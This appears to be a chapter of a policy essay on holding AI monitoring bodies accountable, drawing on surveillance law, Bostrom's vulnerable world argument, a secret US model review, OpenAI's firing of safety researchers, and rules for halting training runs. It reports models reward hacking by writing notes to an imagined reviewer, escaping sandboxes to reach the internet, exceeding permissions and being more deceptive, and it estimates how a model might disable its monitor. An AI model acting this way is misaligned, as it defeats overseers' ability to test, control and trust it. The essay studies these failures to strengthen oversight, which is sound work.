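The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Britain's interception system violated the right to privacy, according to its press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021). The system's failings were that a minister authorised the interception, applications left out the categories of search terms, and analysts could generally search for a named person without prior approval. Analysts did record a reason for each search, and the commissioner who supervised them was impressed by the quality of the reasons, but written reasons are not enough if the person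 who writes them can also approve the search.

### From spies to AI developers

Most of these requirements also apply to monitoring a company, because they limit officials' discretion whomever they watch. An AI monitoring body could announce that it looks for models that deceive people or escape control, ask an independent board to approve the kinds of records it opens, and log every search. Searching a company's message archive for an engineer's name would be equivalent to searching for an email address, and should need separate approval. Searching rollouts for agents that pass notes to one another normally needs fewer safeguards.

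Some of the requirements apply because individual privacy is at stake. The judges were not persuaded that records of who contacted whom are less sensitive than the messages themselves, because in bulk such records can reveal a person's movements and friendships. A loss curve reveals nothing like that, so a developer can expect less protection for its training measurements than its employees can for their messages, even if both reach the monitors through the same system.

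In another respect, a company should get more protection than a spy's target. States often conceal interception from its targets, since a foreign agent who knew about it would take precautions. A frontier developer would normally know it was being monitored, so the monitoring body has little reason to hide its powers or rules. It does have reason to hide the content of some tests, because a developer that knew the content could train its model to pass them.

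With these adjustments, the eight criteria can be reduced to three questions about any monitoring programme:

1. **Can those subject to it, and the public, learn its scope?** Published rules should cover the purpose, the companies and people affected, the kinds of records, and anyone else who may receive them.
2. **Can they contest it?** Someone independent should approve the scope beforehand. Anyone who objects should get a reasoned and binding decision from someone other than the monitor.
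3. **Can anyone end it?** The programme and the stored data should both have time limits, and a reviewer should be able to order monitors to stop and to delete what they should not have.

A programme can pass this test and still waste money, because the test shows only whether people could discover the waste and act on it.

### How oversight changes character

Officials who build a system that nobody can check rarely intend to. They usually start with a defensible programme and extend it, and each extension looks small beside what already exists.

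Monitoring expands most easily when officials find a new use for data they already hold. Suppose a developer hands over a million transcripts so that officials can look for deceptive models. Two years later, another department wants to search them for breaches of export law, and a third wants to know how the models answer questions about the president. The government would have to justify a new demand for the transcripts, but searching the ones it already has takes almost no effort. The usual protection is purpose limitation, the rule that information gathered for one stated purpose may not be used for another. British law had a strict version for interception. As a general rule, prosecutors could not use intercepted material in court, although the intelligence services could use it to prevent or detect serious crime.

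An absolute ban on using monitoring data for new purposes would sometimes be hard to defend. If monitors looking for deception found evidence of a planned attack, few people would want them to ignore it. A workable compromise would let them report an emergency at once but require new authorisation for any other new use, as if the government were collecting the data for the first time.

Monitoring can also spread to more people. A government that lowers its compute threshold to keep up with more efficient training will reach many developers far from the frontier. Monitoring might next extend to users, because a monitor who sees a dangerous ability in training will want to know whether customers are misusing it, and the best evidence is in their conversations. A programme that began with six companies could then cover hundreds of millions of people.

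Time limits matter because ending a monitoring programme is harder than continuing it. An official who ends one may take the blame if something goes wrong the next month, but nobody takes the blame for letting it run ten years too long. If the programme ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, the burden of making the case shifts to those who want to continue.

Secret criteria make all these extensions harder to notice, because outsiders who have never read a rule cannot tell when it has changed. The most serious change would be for a government to use safety reviews to obtain powerful models for its own ends. The ability to find weaknesses in software makes a model dangerous, and also makes it valuable to an intelligence agency. A safety agency needs to test such a model, but not to use it against anyone.

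### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the strongest argument for far-reaching preventive surveillance. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where nobody can put a ball back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

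Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He argues that states cannot at present reliably stop every individual from doing something highly illegal, and that no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. He adds that people have very different motives, and that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

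Suppose a black ball of the easiest kind appears. Punishment would not deter people who do not care about dying, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. Censorship might delay the idea's spread but could not stop others from rediscovering it, and nobody could remove all glass and metal from circulation. The remaining option is to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

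Bostrom imagines a surveillance system in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers review anything suspicious. At $140 per person, it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year worldwide. Because the system would take years to build and a disaster might come with only hours or days of warning, he considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

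Nick Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make everyone more guarded. Even if the surveillance system he describes were never used, it would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. As a partial remedy, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system operates, and showing each official only what a particular decision requires. He does not say whether the surveillance would be worth it overall.

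The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm. He also worried that very unlikely, extreme cases make a bad guide to policy. His first objection is only moderately strong, since a black ball could arrive without such a trend. The second is stronger, and it also applies to the precautionary principle, because a permanent tyranny might be as bad as the devastation that surveillance was supposed to prevent.

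False alarms are another difficulty, as they are for software that scans transcripts. If the system caught 90% of the 8,000 dangerous people and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 each year, it would flag 111 innocent people for every dangerous one. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, the number would be about 11,000. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He may be right about the public, but even that ratio would require a very accurate system. Surveillance this harsh might also turn some people into enemies of the state.

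For AI, the argument supports much less than universal surveillance. Its most extreme conclusions apply to a weapon that anyone can make at home, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips. Bostrom suggests starting with the fields where black balls seem most likely. In biotechnology, he would track key equipment, monitor scientists in certain laboratories, check customers and improve systems for whistleblowers. Monitoring a few frontier developers is a similarly targeted measure.

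Bostrom also mentions a race to build superintelligent machines, in which a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead. He doubts that domestic surveillance would do much about dangers from rivalry between powerful actors. Watching ordinary citizens would not remove the pressure on the leading developer.

If dangerous training became possible on a home computer, however, his argument would apply much more strongly. A government that lowered its threshold a little each year could end up monitoring hobbyists without ever debating whether it should. Extending monitoring to them should require the legislature's separate approval.

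### The secret federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its full title in the Federal Register is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), though some commentary omits "Advanced".

The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one. A developer can also ask whether a model still under development is covered.

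Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, although that clause is standard in executive orders.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as still unpublished and called it a de facto licensing system.

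Some details have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece relying on Axios's reporting, says that open-source models are exempt and that a company's own staff can make only limited use of a new model during the review. If so, the exemption is odd, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. A smaller company therefore cannot even confirm that it is exempt, while large companies that have read the rules can plan around them. A coalition from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the text.

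There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But she points out that the executive order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. She also objects that an intelligence agency will both assess the models and help decide who gets them first.

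De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, has a good answer to the argument for secrecy. For decades, the US government has published thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies could tell whether the rules applied to them, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI. She also wants published criteria for the roughly 100 organisations that have early access, written reasons for each decision, a way to appeal and yearly statistics.

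People criticise the 30-day limit as both too long and too short. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that some in the industry had wanted the draft's 90 days cut to 14. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review may be too short to identify the risks, or that major developers may decline to take part. Thirty days include about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that evaluators often consider necessary. De Mooy is more concerned that outsiders don't know when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She would let the developer release the model at the end of the period unless the government invoked a specific legal power. That seems right for a voluntary review, since the limit would otherwise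 have little effect.

The review may also not be fully voluntary. During the summer, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and De Mooy thinks companies probably expect resisting to hurt them more than complying. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warns that officials could use their say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is challenging in court. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases, and that companies still decide when and how widely to release their models.

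Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. That aim is legitimate, and the order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it reviews. But those limits are in an unpublished framework, and the NSA, which reviews the models, is also a natural customer for them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has misused its early access, though the public would have little chance of finding out if it had.

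### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also monitor people in ways that are hard to contest. On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff called in three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI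 Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it adds that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

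The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI had put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang says she was told she was fired for her access to an executive's email, which she had asked the company to remove almost a year earlier. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three deny in their open letter being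 the source of The Information's article. Greenblatt also denies leaking to The Information.

An outsider cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it is withholding to protect its former employees' privacy or its own secrets, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their version being believed. OpenAI was also investigating a particular leak, not conducting surveillance without suspicion. It had reason to worry about security, because police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company.

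### Whether watching staff silences them

Korbak says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand, from someone in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But it is plausible, because if the company punished a real leak and cannot explain what was leaked, other employees do not know what to avoid, and their safest course is to say nothing to outsiders.

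The phones make this worse because a personal phone may hold messages to a doctor, a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator. An employee who expects the company to ask for their phone may avoid contacts unrelated to trade secrets. Voorhoof (2021), in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, notes that the Strasbourg judges also found a violation of journalists' right to protect their sources. An evaluator's sources inside a company need protection for much the same reason: fewer people send anything if they think someone else may read it.

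Even a modest loss of candour could matter. Suppose that three engineers know about a dangerous training result and that each has a 10% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

Suppose three engineers know of a problem, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling the outside evaluator. The evaluator then has a 27% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each engineer's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 6%. If 20 engineers know, it falls from 88% to 33%. Fear therefore causes a larger proportional drop for problems that few engineers know about, which are also the ones that outside evaluators most need help to find.

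Monitoring of staff can still support oversight, because companies would stop inviting evaluators if secrets leaked whenever they came. Companies need clearer rules about what staff can share, which Korbak himself wants. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures (the basic designs of its models), so they at least know what they can't share. But the dispute at OpenAI began partly with fears that a new architecture would make models harder to monitor, and a ban on discussing architectures could keep outsiders from hearing about that danger. A better rule would let employees report an architecture's effect on safety without describing its design.

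Searches of personal phones need a separate rule. An independent lawyer could examine messages with a named contact over a stated period and tell the company only whether they contained its secrets. The employee should receive the allegation in writing and be able to answer it before the company decides. OpenAI could still catch a leaker this way, and other staff would have less reason to worry about the company seeing unrelated material on their phones.

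### Applying the test

The five programmes in the table collect very different amounts of information, but the one that collects the most is not necessarily the least accountable. The cloud row describes the proposal that providers report large computing jobs to a central regulator.

| Programme | Can people learn its scope? | Can they contest it? | Can anyone end it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
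| EU information request | Yes; the law is public and the Commission states its purpose | Yes, before the Commission and then in court | Yes; each request is separate, and authorities must delete data they no longer need | Passes |
| Embedded pilot at OpenAI | Mostly; the main terms are public | The company can refuse access; its staff have no clear route | Yes; each pilot has a fixed length | Passes for the company, doubtful for its staff |
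| Cloud reporting | Partly; a customer can know the threshold but not what the provider reported | Hardly; the provider holds the records | Only if the law adds time limits and deletion | Fails without further safeguards |
| Federal review | No; the order is public but the threshold and framework are secret | A developer can decline to take part, but has no published right of appeal | Unclear; nobody has published the rules on extensions | Fails |
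| OpenAI's investigation of its staff | Partly; the company cites clear policies, but the researchers say it never specified the breach in writing | Neither side has described an independent appeal inside the company | Unclear; no time limit is public | Fails on what is public |

The pilots gather far more information about training than the federal review does, but they do better because OpenAI published their main terms and they are temporary. However, the newsletter writer Zvi notes that the dismissals may make OpenAI's staff warier of the newly arrived evaluators. The federal review would be easier to fix than any of the others that fail. Without revealing any tests, the White House could publish the kinds of ability that make a model subject to review, the rules for the 30 days, the limits on how agencies may use the models, and a route of appeal.

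## Acting on findings and holding the monitors to account

Rules on what monitors may see improve safety only if someone acts on the findings. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview had begun, during reinforcement learning, to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model fools its grader instead of doing the task. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the notes appeared, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks.

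Anthropic found this problem itself and fixed it with little effort. Suppose instead that an outside monitoring body finds 40 such notes in the third week of a two-month run, and the company thinks they don't matter. The notes may be a harmless habit left over from tasks that did have a reviewer, or they may be a sign that the model is learning to please whoever grades it, which could later make it harder to test.

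### From a warning to a halt

No law sets a timetable for such a case, so the one below is only a suggestion. It requires stronger evidence for more expensive steps.

| Step | Who decides | By when | Standard of proof | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of wrongly doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor who saw the notes | The same day | Something unexplained | A few minutes and some storage | The evidence may disappear |
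| Verification | A second reviewer, from outside the training team | Two days | The notes are real and recur | Reviewers' time | A real problem passes for a false alarm |
| Developer's reply | The monitoring body judges the reply | Two more days | An explanation that a test could disprove | Engineers' time | Monitors misread something an engineer could explain |
| Escalation | The monitoring body | One day after a poor reply, or at once if harm is imminent | Reasonable suspicion of serious danger | Senior people's time, and some trust | Those who could act do not know |
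| Temporary halt | The developer's head of safety, or an official if the law allows | Within hours | A real possibility of serious harm | Idle computers and a later release | Possibly the harm itself |
| Review | An independent panel | 72 hours after the halt | For a long extension, danger more likely than not | A longer delay | A dangerous run continues |
| Restart | The panel, on conditions written beforehand | When the developer meets them | Good evidence that the developer has found and fixed the cause | More idle time | The same danger returns |

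A record is useful only if it names the person who must decide what happens next. Congressman Casar (2026), questioning Anthropic about its own security incidents, cited OpenAI's admission that a team had seen unauthorised messages from the company's agents in late May but nobody had escalated them.

Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer than necessary. Anyone who closes a warning should therefore write down why, and a colleague should recheck a sample of closed warnings.

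The evidence needed for a halt depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *F* be the cost of a needless halt, *M* the cost of letting a dangerous run continue, and *q* the probability that the warning is real. A halt is the better choice when

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*, which means *q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a short halt costs $15m, as assumed earlier, and a missed danger costs $1.5bn, the threshold for halting is about 1%. The automated monitor in the earlier example was right about one flag in 112, or 0.9%, so a single flag would not quite justify a halt. Once a second, independent monitor had flagged the same transcript, the probability that the flag was right rose to 45%, well above the threshold. Quick verification is therefore worth a short delay. If the halt lasted long enough to cost $1.5bn too, the threshold would rise to 50%.

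Nobody knows how much harm a missed danger would do, but the formula still shows why different halts need different standards of evidence. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would rule out almost any useful halt. A halt of a few days needs only a real possibility of serious harm, while one lasting months should need much stronger evidence.

OpenAI has set low thresholds for some of its decisions to pause work. On 7 August it paused the work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security controls, because it could not "rule out" that the model had critical hacking skills, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a likely breach of a critical security boundary, its 30-minute rule for pausing a run also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

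That rule works for a boundary such as internet access, because people can usually tell from logs whether an agent crossed it. It would work badly for the notes to the reviewer, because nobody could conclusively show that they were harmless, and the run would be stopped permanently.

The developer should therefore reply with a testable explanation. If the engineers think the notes come from old tasks with a reviewer, they can train a copy of the checkpoint without those tasks and see whether the notes fade. An evasive reply should count as a failure to answer. Casar sent Anthropic questions on 10 August and received a reply on 24 August. He complained that the company had not fully answered most of them, but as a single congressman he could do little more than write again. One of the unanswered questions was when the company's staff must report incidents to its leadership, to affected parties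 and to the government.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take their findings first to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is formally accountable for the response. That employee may want to play down a problem that is expensive to fix, or may lack the authority to fix it. Serious or unresolved concerns should then go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Escalation helps only if that body is independent and can compel management to act.

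If both fail, the evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Charnock and colleagues suggest reserving this for especially serious cases, such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible violation of the law. They accept that such reports could make companies less willing to invite evaluators, and they do not say exactly what should trigger each step. METR's public report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no formal escalation process. Anthropic fixed one fault within a day, but METR would have had no agreed route if the company had refused.

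### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to pause training and when to restart it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, after the two-week pause had ended, OpenAI disclosed it publicly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

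OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. It described the new controls in general terms but published no pass mark and did not name the person or committee that approved the restart. Since METR's inquiry had not covered training, OpenAI relied on its own account of the cause when it restarted the run.

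OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it uses to run the monitored models. It also says the tighter security came at great cost and delayed its research.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 31 August Anthropic became the second leading AI company to reveal a pause. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks) to train unreleased models for several weeks. It resumed most of this training after building software to detect and block attempts to escape. Some environments needed human review before they could be used again, and others needed a better version of the software.

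Anthropic had set a clearer condition for restarting in April, when it froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and returned each one to use only after fixing it. An outsider could have checked whether this condition was met, but Anthropic did the checking itself.

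Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its control over them, but weakened that promise in February. Anthropic still paused some training that summer. Companies can evidently pause without a binding promise, but without one, nobody can hold them to a pause.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a misconfiguration that the August requirements had not prevented and gained limited internet access. In *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, Singh reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models resumed on 1 October, with frontier training cut off from the internet. OpenAI announced this three weeks later. Singh dates the model's escape to 2 September, but the Press Trust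 of India's date of 20 September fits better with OpenAI's announcement of the pause later that month.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. That decision did not stop training, and the company hoped to train the same base model further.

Companies can stop a run faster than any outside body, and these pauses show that they sometimes do. The pauses would be more convincing if the developer announced each one when it began, published the conditions for restarting and let an evaluator confirm that it had met them. Announcing a pause would tell competitors about a delay, but OpenAI and Anthropic revealed their pauses within weeks anyway.

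### A safety case for continuing to train

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing frontier reinforcement learning. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure this would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if fully carried out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

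*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, which includes training. Training is harder to justify with a safety case because the model keeps changing after someone approves the argument.

For the run with the strange notes, the developer might claim that another two weeks of training will not lead to harm outside the company. It could support this with three claims: the model cannot leave its sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer system), monitors would catch an attempt in time, and the model is not inclined to try.

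Suppose one attempt in 100 gets out of the sandbox and monitors miss one attempt in ten. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed is one in 1,000. But a model capable enough to escape may also know how to disable the monitor, which could raise the chance to nearly one in 100. Whoever judges the case should examine such assumptions most closely.

The claim about the model's inclinations is the hardest to support. OpenAI built a test from the most difficult tasks involved in the Hugging Face incident. Its older GPT-5.6 Sol model, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but tests can miss such inclinations. Charnock and colleagues cite a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it,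 although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks did not warn of misalignment as severe as its own incidents revealed.

To help with unknown risks, the safety case should include a forecast of the model's behaviour over the next two weeks. If the model behaves in a way that was not forecast, such as writing to a reviewer who does not exist, the developer should have to reopen the case.

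OpenAI would largely judge its own safety cases. It says its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and its Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Their members know the models well, but they belong to the organisation that wants to continue training. An outside evaluator could write the case against continuing, and the committee would have to answer it before the run went on. This would take evaluators' time and require access to the evidence.

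Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could set common requirements for safety cases, so that companies could not each choose an easy standard. But it would be a poor final judge if the companies controlled its funding or appointments. Ziosi and colleagues recommend setting criteria at the start of risk management, before anyone analyses a particular risk. Before a training run begins, developers should likewise decide what would stop it, because they have less to lose by being strict at that point.

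### Rules for the monitoring body

A body that can help stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars needs limits on its own power. Each of the following safeguards prevents a particular abuse, but most also make the body's work somewhat slower or less secret.

| Safeguard | Abuse it prevents | Cost to speed or secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Monitors move on to subjects nobody approved | A surprise outside the mandate has to wait for permission |
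| Logged access | Monitors browse secrets or private messages | The log reveals what they suspect |
| Limits on retention and sharing | Officials reuse old data for new purposes | Evidence may be gone when someone needs it, and other agencies get it later |
| Reasons for each demand | Fishing expeditions and grudges | Writing takes time, and the developer learns what worries the monitors |
| Prompt appeal | Pointless or vindictive demands and halts | A developer can appeal to gain time |
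| Published statistics | Monitoring grows unnoticed | With so few developers, a number may identify one |
| Narrow redaction | A company or agency hides an embarrassing finding | Checking takes time, and a secret may slip through |
| Whistleblower protection | Managers bury a warning | Someone may reveal a secret by mistake or out of malice |
| Independent review | Monitors judge their own conduct | More people see the secrets |
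| Expiry date | The programme outlives its purpose | Monitoring may lapse while legislators argue |

Some of these drawbacks are easy to reduce. The monitoring body can delete its copies of rollouts while the developer keeps the originals, so evidence survives without building up in a government database. The log should be stored where the monitors cannot edit it, and the developer should normally see it only after a case has closed.

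Statistics should cover errors as well as activity. A yearly table could give the number of demands, appeals, successful appeals and halts, and the share of warnings that were false alarms. If monitors opened 5,000 employee messages and found one useful fact, a legislature would have good reason to narrow their access. If developers won half their appeals, the legislature would have reason to ask whether the demands were careless. Where a figure would identify a company, the body could delay publishing it by a year.

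Appeals against halts need different rules from appeals against demands for records. The run should stay stopped while a developer appeals a short halt, because the developer loses only time and can later resume from a checkpoint. Monitors should not read private messages while a demand for them is under appeal, because a successful appeal could not undo the disclosure.

Whistleblower protection has to cover the monitors' own staff as well as the developer's engineers. Charnock and colleagues want individual evaluators to be able to report serious safety risks or wrongdoing to the relevant authorities without retaliation from the developer or from their own employer. An evaluation company that hopes for another contract might otherwise suppress a finding that its client dislikes. The law should name a secure place to report such concerns, so that staff can raise them without leaking trade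 secrets to the press.

### British commissioners and American inspectors general

Britain has already replaced the interception system that the European Court of Human Rights condemned. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, before issuing an interception warrant. The commissioner reviews whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and a staff who inspect how public authorities use their powers.

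The Act gives the commissioner considerable independence. The prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years, but removing one normally requires a vote in both houses of Parliament. Officials must provide the documents the commissioner needs, and people can pass information to the commissioner without breaching a duty of confidence. The commissioner submits a yearly report that includes statistics. The prime minister must publish it but may leave out material that would harm national security.

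A similar commissioner for AI could approve which kinds of records monitors may open, inspect their access logs and order them to destroy material they should not have. But a judge who checks officials for excessive surveillance does not normally check whether they have looked closely enough. The commissioner also could not tell whether the 40 notes were dangerous. And the British Act gives its commissioner no authority over a private evaluator whom a developer invites in.

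American inspectors general are better placed to find out why a monitoring body ignored a warning. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to their agency's records and lets them audit its work, investigate misconduct and subpoena documents from outsiders. They report to Congress twice a year. If they find an especially serious problem, they report it to the head of the agency, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. They must generally protect the identity of employees who complain to them. One inspector general criticised the delay at Davis-Besse, and others investigate bank failures.

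An inspector general could compare an AI agency's warnings with its decisions and discover that officials had repeatedly deferred to one company. But inspectors general can only recommend changes. They cannot approve a search in advance, halt a training run or overrule a decision to restart one. In the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, the secretary can also block some of the department's inspector general's work on national security grounds, but must tell Congress why.

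Inspectors general are also less secure in their posts than British commissioners. A president can remove them but must by law give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

An AI monitoring body would need a judge to approve its most intrusive searches and an inspector to review its failures to act afterwards. Neither could do the technical work, so both would need advisers who understand AI training and do not work for the developers or the monitors.

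### Whether the safeguards make oversight too slow

Most of the ten safeguards take no time in an emergency. Developers and officials may fairly worry that a body bound by them would act too slowly, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days, but a mandate exists before the warning arrives, and statistics, deletion and expiry dates come later. Only prior approval, written reasons and appeals can delay an urgent decision, and a law can postpone those for a short time.

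In Britain, a minister can issue an urgent warrant without a judge's approval, but a judicial commissioner must review it by the end of the third working day after it was issued. If the commissioner refuses to approve it, the warrant ends, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected.

An AI law could let a senior official who has recorded the reason in a few sentences halt a training run for up to 72 hours. An independent reviewer would have to confirm or end the halt within that time. The official could not order another halt on the same evidence, and the monitoring body would publish how many emergency halts were ordered and how many the reviewer ended early.

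Officials might still misuse this power. If they wrongly halted each of six developers twice a year, at $15m per halt, the cost would be $180m a year. A hostile government could also time a halt to spoil a critic's product launch. The short limit reduces the damage, and an official who acted in bad faith should face dismissal.

The emergency power should cover stopping a run and preserving its records, but not reading employees' messages. The state could compensate a developer for the money and time lost to a mistaken halt, but it could not restore employees' privacy. Even with this power, the state would be slower than an engineer who can stop a run within minutes, so the developer's staff should act first and the state should step in only if they refuse or fail to notice the problem.

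Safeguards on monitors did not cause the delays that mattered most in 2026. OpenAI's staff first saw the message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and no judge, appeal or outside reviewer stopped the company from acting during that time.
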